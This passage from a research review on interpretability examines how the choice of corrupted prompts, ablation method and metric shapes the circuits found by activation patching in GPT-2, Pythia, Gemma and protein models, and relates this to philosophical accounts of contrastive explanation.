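The real model puts more probability on the first 15 to 20 years after the start year than on later ones, so on an 01-prompt it should favour small numbers, which are wrong for most of the original start years. This probably explains why O'Neill and Bui measured an average of −40.3% for the corrupted model, when an even spread of probability would average zero. Their standard deviation across prompts was 55.3 percentage points, close to the 57 that an even spread implies, so the strength of the real contrast also varies a great deal.

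Weak contrasts also distort faithfulness scores that divide by the gap. If a circuit's score differs from the full model's by 0.05, the error in the idealised example is 2.5% when the start year is 98 but 245% when it is 02. Wu and colleagues, who also use a start year ending in 01 as their corrupted input, found that the worst faithfulness scores in real circuits usually came from prompts where the clean and corrupted outputs hardly differed. The circuit's actual error on those prompts tended to be small. They recommend being more lenient towards such prompts when judging a circuit over a whole dataset.

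The start year 01 is also unusual for GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit's heads attend to it rather weakly, so the contrast changes how strongly the heads attend to the year as well as which year they attend to. Patching only the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, lowered the circuit's performance by 15%, while patching the values, which carry the information the heads copy, disrupted it completely. Most, but not all, of the effect therefore comes from the year itself.

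### Other replacements

Replacing the start year with a random year instead of 01 would trace the same variable and avoid the weak attention at 01, but it would need a different measure. If 15 replaces 32, the corrupted run gives some probability to the years from 16 to 32, so the score falls. If 70 replaces 32, the corrupted run gives more probability to years above 70, which are also above 32, so in the idealised model the score stays at +1 even though the cutoff has moved by 38 years. This can't happen with 01, which is always earlier than the clean start year. With random years, an experimenter could instead measure the probability of the years between the two cutoffs, which are valid completions only for the earlier start year.

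Changes elsewhere in the sentence would trace other variables. The examples below all start from "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17":

| Change | Corrupted prompt | What patching could trace |
|---|---|---|
| noun | "The dynasty lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | how long the event is likely to last |
| both centuries | "The war lasted from the year 1632 to the year 16" | which century the sentence is about |
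| first century | "The war lasted from the year 1632 to the year 17" | whether the model compares whole years or only their last two digits |
| last century | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 16" | whether the end year can follow the start year |

Changing the noun should mainly affect how far the probability extends beyond 32. Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has learned typical durations, which would explain why the probability drops after 15 to 20 years. The probability difference would barely change if the predicted duration went from 20 years to 50, because both put the end year above 32. The average predicted end year would be a better measure. MLP 11 would be worth testing with this contrast, since it seems to limit the predicted duration.

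Changing both centuries doesn't change which two-digit answers are correct, so the probability difference should hardly change. Changing only the first century makes every two-digit answer correct, because any year in the 1700s is later than 1632. GPT-2's cutoff at 32 should then disappear if the model compares whole years, so a cutoff that stays would mean it compares only the last two digits.

Changing only the last century in the prompt to 16 leaves no sensible way to complete the sentence, because no year in the 1600s is later than 1732. This change comes closer to varying whether greater-than applies, but it alters only the final token, so patching would miss the early components that process the start year.

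O'Neill and Bui compared this last change with 01, but without using patching to find the circuit. They trained a small autoencoder to turn each head's output into one of a limited set of codes, then selected the heads with the most codes that appeared only on normal prompts. Prompts with an impossible last century identified the heads of the published circuit better than 01-prompts did, even though Hanna and colleagues had used 01-prompts to find that circuit. O'Neill and Bui's explanation is that the circuit probably stays active when the start year is 01. A method that looks for heads switching on and off needs a prompt that turns the circuit off, while patching can detect a head that stays on but carries a different year.

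### Later use of the 01-prompts

Researchers have reused the 01-corruption many times since 2023, usually as a standard part of the greater-than task. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) pairs a start year of 1363 with 1301. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 1973 with 1901 and describes the change as preserving the sentence's meaning but removing the constraint on the answer. The change removes the constraint that the year's last two digits must be above 73, but the corrupted sentence still calls for a year after 1901, and a model can apply the same greater-than computation to it.

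Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about half of the published circuit's connections without making it less faithful. Corrupting the circuit also changed the model's behaviour more than corrupting the entire model did. This odd result disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead, so it depends on the 01-prompts or on something else about this kind of patching. They concluded that a circuit's quality can't be judged only by the damage from knocking it out.

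Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used a different reference, replacing the heads outside the circuit with average activations from 100 prompts whose end century came before the start century. With all the MLPs left in place, the published heads scored 76.8%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. This suggests that the same heads are nearly sufficient under a different contrast. It is hard to tell how much they contribute, because the reported score with every head ablated is −2.095, and the score is a probability difference, which cannot be lower than −1. The same number appears in the results for another task, so it is probably a copying error.

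Even when a method avoids corrupted prompts, its evaluation can depend on them. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that prompt pairs tie a circuit to choices about prompt design. Their method looks for patterns in the model's gradients that stay the same across paraphrases. But to test its rankings, they replace the top components' activations with those from corrupted prompts, which use 01 for year spans and price ranges. A component that helps determine whether greater-than applies could therefore rank highly and still appear useless in the test.

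In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They left out the greater-than task, citing Hanna and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small's top answer is always right, which leaves no errors to reproduce. That finding covers only prompts that call for a later year. When the sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year, GPT-2 small makes errors, and the greater-than circuit produces them.

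## When a new contrast gives a new circuit, has the model's mechanism changed?

If a researcher changes only the corrupted prompt, the model's run on the clean prompt stays the same. GPT-2 small computes the same activations for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" whether the corrupted prompt swaps the names or introduces three new ones. The attention heads rank very differently under these two corrupted prompts, but the mechanism that produces "Mary" in the clean run cannot have changed. This argument is weaker for denoising, which measures effects in the corrupted run, because the model may process different corrupted prompts in different ways.

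Two circuits can differ for three reasons. The contrasts may trace different variables, as when one pair of prompts changes the position of the repeated name and another changes its identity. The search may have picked different subgraphs that do the same job, which can happen even with the same contrast. Or the model may use different mechanisms on different prompts, such as active and passive sentences. The component lists differ in all three cases, so comparing them is not enough to identify the reason.

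### Contrasts that trace different variables

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then give Peru, and the model should answer "Lima". *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied five such tasks in Gemma-2 2B. Its circuits consist of connections between positions in the prompt: the example inputs, the example outputs, the query and the separators between them.

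The corrupted prompt used to find the circuits replaced every input and output, including the query, with random words but kept the separators. In the first, simple circuit, each example's output reads from its own input, and the last position reads from the query and all the example outputs. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capital cities. With added connections between different examples, the circuits kept at least 90% on all five tasks when the prompt contained ten examples.

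Corrupting a prompt with random words changes several variables at once: the particular words, the kinds of words, and the relation between each input and its output. The resulting circuit shows which connections matter but not what they carry. To find that out, Bakalova and colleagues patched one group of connections at a time, using activations from prompts with smaller changes. Performance was preserved when the connections from the example outputs to the last position carried activations from other correct examples of the same task, but it was mostly lost when the inputs or outputs in those examples were arbitrary words. These connections therefore carry information about the task, not the particular words.

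A researcher who used only other correct examples as corrupted prompts would leave these connections out of the circuit, while one who used random words would include them, even though both were studying the same mechanism in the same model.

Cho and colleagues (2025) zeroed the connections that run through the separators, found that performance suffered, and concluded that these connections carry the example's input. When Bakalova and colleagues instead replaced them with activations from random-word prompts, performance suffered little. They suggest that zeroing may only have removed the information that the prompt follows a template, whereas their own corrupted prompts keep it. The two studies also used different separators, a word in one and a punctuation mark in the other, so both conclusions could be right for their own prompts.

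A contrast can also change a variable by accident. Researchers tracing how a small transformer completes Python docstrings replaced the word "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent. But a head in the first layer treats "param" specially, so the edit changed more than they intended.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, changed only the comparison prompts and recorded what happened to the circuit. Their aim is steering, which means adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They do not patch. They use sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, then link two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompts and their directions are similar. Each link gets a score:

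$$\text{score} = \text{frequency in target prompts} - \text{frequency in comparison prompts}$$

The 30 highest-scoring links form the circuit. The subtraction acts much like a contrast in patching, because a link equally common in both sets scores zero, however important it is to the behaviour.

The table gives their results for Gemma-2 2B on two tasks, reducing toxic text and reducing sycophancy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the view of a person described in a multiple-choice question. Edge overlap is the number of links two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either one. The reduction is the average fall in the probability of the unwanted behaviour after steering.

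| Comparison prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap with original | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap with original | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same domain | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Target and comparison sets both redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

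On the toxicity task, the circuit found with general web text had only 7% of its links in common with the original circuit, but steering still worked, about 30% less strongly. The steering vector is an average of feature directions, and different sets of features can have similar averages. The vectors from these two circuits had a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. Redrawing both sets from the original data lowered the overlap to 0.43, so the overlap of 0.36 for Wikipedia text is only a small further drop.

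On the sycophancy task, the circuits found with Wikipedia or web text as the comparison prompts shared no links with the original, and steering did not reduce sycophancy at any strength. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format: every target prompt is a multiple-choice question and ordinary text is not, so features that respond to the format score higher. In this case, the new contrast traces a different variable. But format can't be the only problem, because a new draw of comparison prompts from the same domain also did badly, reducing sycophancy by only 0.014. Elsewhere, Saadatinia and colleagues treat effects below 0.02 as noise.

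### Several ways to remove one variable

The best evidence against a strong dependence on the corrupted prompt comes from protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. If the model can find the second copy, it can use it to predict the hidden amino acid. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that does this in the model ESM-3.

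Their corrupted sequences all damage the copy that does not contain the hidden amino acid. They compared circuits from four ways of doing so:

| Change to the other copy | What the change preserves |
|---|---|
| Replace every amino acid with its likeliest evolutionary substitute | chemical similarity at each place |
| Replace half of them with their least likely substitutes | the other half of the copy |
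| Shuffle the copy | which amino acids it contains |
| Replace every amino acid with a mask | only the copy's length |

For each change, they ranked the model's heads and MLPs with a gradient-based approximation to patching and added components until the circuit was 85% faithful. Replacing every amino acid with its most likely substitute gave the smallest circuits, with about 14% of the components for exact repeats and 17% for repeats with mutations. The circuits from the other changes contained most of these components plus others.

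Pomerants and colleagues then tested each circuit with replacement activations from the other corruptions, scoring it relative to the circuit found with the corruption in use. Faithfulness stayed comparable throughout, even when small circuits were tested under corruptions that had produced larger ones. In the task with mutated repeats, shuffling recovered 83.29% of the individual neurons that the likeliest-substitute change had identified, and 73.5% of those that respond to biological properties, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids.

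These recovery rates are high, considering how much the neurons varied even when the corruption stayed the same. Across five searches with different data, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. Attention heads were far more stable, with 149 of 180 appearing in at least four.

Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corrupted sequence affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it identifies. This counts against the idea that every new corrupted prompt reveals a new circuit. But all four changes remove the same variable, whether the other copy still matches. They differ in what else they disturb, and the circuit sizes fit that difference. The likeliest-substitute change preserves the chemistry, so a component that detects only chemical properties should respond weakly to it and drop out of the circuit. Masking also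 disturbs the chemistry, so it should bring in more components.

In the IOI experiments, by comparison, swapping the names and replacing them with three new ones change different variables. A closer protein equivalent would change only the amino acid that matches the hidden position and leave the rest of the repeat intact. This would change the answer but hardly affect the evidence that the segments repeat, so patching might miss components that detect the repetition. The protein study did not include such a change. It provides good evidence that several ways of removing one variable can lead to the same core circuit, but it doesn't show that contrasts in different variables would.

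### Different circuits from the same kind of contrast

Circuits can also differ when the contrast stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and should then produce the sixth. The datasets covered four word-frequency bands, from common to rarer words, plus a mixed control set. The researchers drew three samples for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC, which prunes edges one by one, on each model and sample, producing 75 circuits.

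Every corrupted prompt had random words from the same frequency band in place of the five repeated words, so nothing in it indicated the sixth word. The study therefore shows how much circuits can differ when the words in the prompts change but the contrast stays the same.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Transfer of band-specific edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
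| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap is statistically reliable in every model. These gaps alone don't show that the models process rare and common words differently, because most of the variation occurs within a band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found from two different samples of the same band differ in more than half of their edges.

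The last column shows whether the differences between bands matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the edges added for rare words were specific to rare words, they should have improved accuracy mainly on those words. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The advantage on their own band was at most 2.9 points in every model, and it disappeared when zeros replaced the corrupted activations.

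Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model larger than 70M parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4b, probably because the model has redundant routes. If either of two routes is enough for the task, a pruning algorithm can remove one but must keep the other, and small differences in the data can determine which. The intersection of many circuits may therefore contain neither route.

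Activations were also interchangeable between bands. In models with at least 160M parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. At the best layer, the model gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, selected by the first token in the prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, while the memorised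 answers depended on MLPs in the same layers.

In these six models, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, close to the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The corruption again always replaced the content of the prompt but kept the token that selects the rule, so this check varied the mechanism but not the type of contrast.

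A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Edges specific to one band kept 94% to 99% of their benefit on other bands, and the edges common to most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

The choice of search method can affect the circuit more than the choice of data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two gradient-based methods to six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who changed both the contrast and the search method could easily mistake the effect of the method for an effect of the contrast.

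### Different prompts, different mechanisms

When the clean prompts change, the model's mechanism may actually change too. Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different wordings of the greater-than task. They also compared GPT-2 small's circuits for 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

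Averaging over a mixed dataset, as most circuit studies do, would hide this split. Since a task can be worded in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers it, or predict how steering such a circuit would affect an untested wording. They also tried sparse training, which tends to concentrate a task in fewer components, but found no strong evidence that it solved the problem.

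An overlap close to zero is stronger evidence than the gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 between frequency bands, but it is still evidence only about structure. A researcher also has to test each circuit on the other circuit's prompts.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task, using four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. They found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

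| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching items to containers | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Where only one circuit transferred, they suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may be distinct but overlap.

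The difference could be large. In one version of the container task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is given a list of items and the boxes that hold them, and must output the contents of a given box. The circuit found using questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. It was lower for pairs with no transfer, at 0.45, but still higher than the overlap between interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4b.

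High faithfulness doesn't show that there is only one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and container questions in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on container questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Container questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

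The circuits for the separate tasks hardly work on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for container questions, and 2% in neither. It combines two mechanisms, but you can't tell this from its faithfulness scores. A dataset with several contrasts could likewise produce one circuit that mixes components for different variables.

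New clean prompts also need new corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompts for one wording change only whether the subject is singular or plural, while those for another wording also change the grammar, the circuits may differ because the contrasts differ. A researcher has to check that both contrasts change the same variable before attributing the difference between the circuits to the mechanism.

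### Evaluating each circuit under every contrast

The explanations predict different results when a researcher tests each circuit under the other contrasts. The faithfulness formula from MIB needs only an index for the contrast. Let $m_j(C_i)$ be the score of the circuit found with contrast $i$ when everything outside it takes its activations from the corrupted prompt of contrast $j$, and let $m_j(\varnothing)$ be the score with no circuit. Then

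$$f_{ij} = \frac{m_j(C_i) - m_j(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m_j(\varnothing)}$$

is the faithfulness of circuit $i$ under contrast $j$. The comparison that matters is between $f_{ij}$ and $f_{jj}$, the score of the circuit found with contrast $j$ itself.

In the earlier toy model, $Y = 3AP$, where $A$ is which name is repeated and $P$ is whether a name is due, a contrast that changes only one variable leads to a circuit with just that variable's component. Testing each circuit under each contrast gives these scores:

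| Circuit | A changes | P changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Component for P | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both components | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each single-component circuit is perfectly faithful under its own contrast but fails under the other. The score of −1 matches the earlier result, where denoising $P$ alone moved the output from 0 to −3 instead of to the clean value of 3. The circuit with both components works under every contrast.

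The account of the IOI circuit implies a similar result for GPT-2 small. A circuit found by changing only the name should leave out most of the induction heads. When only the position changes, these heads would carry the wrong position and direct the name movers to "John". The denominator is close to zero for that contrast, so the researcher would again need to measure the fall from the clean score.

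Cross-evaluation needs a baseline, which a researcher can get by repeating the search within one contrast on fresh prompts of the same kind. In the Pythia models, a circuit found on one sample had between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy when tested on another sample from the same band, even where few edges recurred. If circuits from two contrasts overlap at least as much as circuits from repeated searches within one contrast, variation between searches is enough to explain the difference.

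| Overlap between contrasts, relative to repeated searches | Transfer | Likely reading | What could also explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | In both directions | The contrasts trace the same variables | Both contrasts may leave the same part of the mechanism undetected |
| Lower | In both directions | The circuits are interchangeable | The components may be useful for almost any task |
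| Lower | In one direction | One circuit covers more variables, or a broader mechanism | One circuit may simply be larger |
| Lower | In neither direction, with the same clean prompts | The contrasts trace different variables | The circuits may be too small or too unfaithful to transfer |
| Lower | In neither direction, with different clean prompts | The mechanisms differ | The contrasts may differ as well |

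One-way transfer is the hardest result to interpret. In the protein study, the circuit for repeats with mutations worked on exact repeats, but the circuit for exact repeats did not fully work on mutated ones. This makes sense if the model uses the same basic mechanism for both and needs something extra to handle mutations. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, which may explain why they transferred better. In the subject–verb task, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Comparing circuits of equal size would help rule out size as the explanation.

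Transfer in both directions can also be misleading, because some components matter for nearly everything a model does. Li and Subramani zeroed the heads and MLPs in each task's circuit. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks shared many MLPs.

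This seems to conflict with the finding that circuits for addition and container questions barely transfer, but the two studies used different tests. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, while Rai and colleagues kept the circuit and corrupted the rest. Removing a component that every task needs will harm every task, though keeping it may not be enough to perform any of them. The cross-evaluation above keeps the circuit, so it is the stricter test. Also testing a circuit from an unrelated task would show how much of the transfer comes from general-purpose components.

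Studying individual neurons avoids some of this problem but makes the results of repeated searches less stable. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own neurons harmed it far more than removing those of another task. But with the same method that gave the 0.7-point difference, neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole heads and MLPs. Because the neurons vary so much between examples, it would be hard to detect an effect of the contrast by comparing lists of them.

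A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the researcher evaluates it by component or by edge. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any of its edges is in the circuit. In the Pythia models, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions from 12–62% to 51–99%. A circuit could then appear to work under a new contrast because of edges that the search had rejected. Keeping only the selected edges avoids this.

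If neither circuit transfers and the clean prompts differ, copying activations between the prompts can provide further evidence. Suppose an active and a passive sentence both require the model to pick out a name, and we copy the activation at the last position from one into the other. If the model then gives the answer to the source sentence, it represents the answer in the same way for both sentences at that point. Repeating this at earlier layers and positions can show where the computations diverge. The model may process the two sentences with different heads but select the name with the same ones, in which case only part of the mechanism has changed.

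## Does a task have a correct circuit apart from any contrast?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of clean prompts doesn't determine a best circuit until the researcher also specifies what replaces the activations outside the circuit and how to score the result. They support this by re-testing published circuits, whose scores vary greatly depending on the test, and by studying tiny models that run a known program.

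### The IOI circuit under other tests

The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with ABC averages. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them, and based the averages on about seven prompts per template. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
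|---|---|
| ablate connections instead of whole heads | substantially higher |
| use activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages | lower, but reliably so only when ablating whole heads |
| ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| average over more ABC prompts | higher |
| use only sentences with the answer second among the opening names | higher than with the answer first |

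Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates connections at those positions. The median score under that test is well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that this result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

The scores also vary widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores can span 50 percentage points. A few reach tens of thousands of percent because each score is a ratio, and its denominator, the full model's logit difference, is sometimes close to zero.

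Only some of this supports the view that a circuit depends on the contrast. Miller and colleagues think two of the choices have a right answer, because a circuit made of connections needs a test on connections, and one with specified positions needs a test at those positions. An original test that did otherwise didn't fit the hypothesis. The choice of replacement activations is different, because changing them changes what the circuit has to do.

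A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows this. The possible answers are football, basketball and baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with an average, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations favoured the wrong sport. When they kept the circuit and replaced only the activations outside it, accuracy was far higher with averages than with the other athlete's activations, which again gave 0%. With averages, the circuit only has to supply the sport, but with the other athlete's activations it has to outweigh a competing answer. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a complete circuit.

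### A connection that carries only position

X-Proportion is a small transformer compiled from a program with Tracr. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the share of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. The MLP marks which letters are x, and the head averages the marks over the positions so far.

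One connection runs directly from the input to that head. The model uses it only for the position of each letter, which the head needs to average over the right letters. The third letter of a string is in third position whatever the letter is, so copying this connection's activation from another string changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so under that method the circuit must include the connection.

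This difference had already distorted a comparison of search methods. The 2023 study that introduced ACDC tested three methods on compiled models such as X-Proportion. All three replaced activations with those from other prompts, or approximated doing so, but the study scored them against the connections needed under zero ablation. The methods therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score connections instead of whole components, and compared all three with the connections needed when activations are replaced with those from another prompt. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

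Miller and colleagues conclude that the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. X-Proportion's full program is available, so there is no need to disagree about how it works, and the head uses positions under either definition. The choice of ablation changes which of the model's operations count as the circuit for this task.

Even activations from real prompts would reveal the connection if the experimenter copied them between positions. Suppose we take the position information in the head's query at the second letter of "y, x, z, x, w" and insert it at the fifth. The head should then average over the first two letters and output 0.5 instead of 0.4. Matching prompts position by position is part of the contrast, and it hides this connection.

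### Benchmarks that fix the prompt pairs

Mueller and colleagues built the same conclusion into their benchmark, MIB. They write that the corrupted prompt, which they call the counterfactual input, largely defines the task, so each prompt in MIB comes with fixed corrupted versions. Otherwise, two teams could submit circuits for "the IOI task" that perform different functions.

Mueller and colleagues give the example of an IOI prompt in which a randomly chosen name replaces one of the original names. The circuit then has to favour the correct name over a random one. They point out that producing the correct name also requires ranking it above every other word in the vocabulary.

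They add that the metric also defines the task, and they score each search method in two ways, both of which measure faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The first score rewards circuits for favouring the right answer as strongly as possible, even more strongly than the full model does. The second penalises any departure from the full model, in either direction. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right name's logit, so including them should usually hurt a circuit's first score but can improve its second.

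A 2025 competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB's prompt pairs to compare new methods. Four teams submitted ten methods across its two tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the best new circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is ideal, compared with 0.03 for the best earlier methods and 0.75 for random circuits.

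The results also compare two versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. One estimates the effect of inserting activations from the paired corrupted prompt, and the other estimates the effect of inserting averages. The version using corrupted prompts came closer to the full model in all 11 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its distance from the full model was 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the version using averages.

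All these tests scored circuits using the paired prompts, which gave an advantage to the version that also searched with them. The order reversed on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a score of how well each method picks out the built-in connections, where 1 is perfect, the version with averages got 0.78 and the version with paired prompts got 0.73.

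### "Why this rather than that?"

Philosophers have made a similar point about ordinary explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses an example in which a peasant in India blames a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years. The lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

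In a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", P is the effect to explain, and Lipton calls Q the foil. A different foil can require a different answer. A good answer often cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both had it, syphilis doesn't explain the difference, even though it still caused Smith's paresis.

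Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, shows how a claim can apply to one part of an event and not to another. In his example, Mrs Murphy feeds her cat on purpose but gives it dog food by mistake. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied this kind of distinction to why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last of these. Khalifa, who holds that explanations are contrastive in general, gives the example of Jane doing well in chemistry. Explaining why Jane rather than John did well requires a very different answer from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

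In activation patching, the clean run supplies P and the corrupted run supplies Q. For the usual IOI pair, the question is why the model answers "Mary" on the clean prompt when it answers "John" on the corrupted one. Like syphilis in both patients, a component with the same activation in both runs may be a necessary cause of the outcome, but it doesn't explain the difference.

Lipton also points out that using Jones as a foil for Smith holds fixed everything the two have in common, even if nobody can list it all. Patching has the same advantage. A researcher can study how GPT-2 small predicts one name rather than another without first finding out how it recognises English or predicts that the next word is a name.

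Patching allows a better comparison than the medical case does. Lipton says that ideally we would compare Smith with the same Smith in a world where he didn't have paresis. Nobody can observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead. With a language model, the researcher can run the same prompt again and change a single activation.

### Where the comparison is loose

In the question "Why P rather than Q?", P and Q are outcomes, and they don't determine the contrast between prompts. If the clean prompt is "John and Mary … John", both "John and Mary … Mary" and "Mary and John … Mary" change the answer from "Mary" to "John". Only the first also changes the position of the repeated name, so the induction heads should matter much more under it. "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" therefore corresponds to at least two experiments with different results.

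A contrast can also lack a foil. The two IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the opening names both lead to "Mary", so there is no difference in answer to explain. Patching between them is still informative because an internal variable differs.

A circuit should also explain more than a typical answer to a why-question. Saying that only Smith had syphilis explains the contrast with Jones without describing how syphilis damages the brain. A circuit should describe the steps between the prompt and the answer, and some of those steps can depend on information that both prompts share. For example, the head in X-Proportion needs positions to compute a proportion, whichever comparison string the experimenter chooses.

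Van Fraassen says a why-question involves a fact, its alternatives, and the kind of answer that would be relevant. The answer to "Why does the blood circulate?" could be that the heart pumps it or that the body's tissues need oxygen, depending on which kind of answer is wanted. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether to look for attention heads or neurons, and whether to stop at the strongest causes or trace the whole route. Two researchers could therefore use the same prompts and still want different circuits.

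Philosophers disagree about the claim that every explanation is contrastive. The argument about circuits doesn't depend on that claim, because a patching experiment always compares one set of activations with another.

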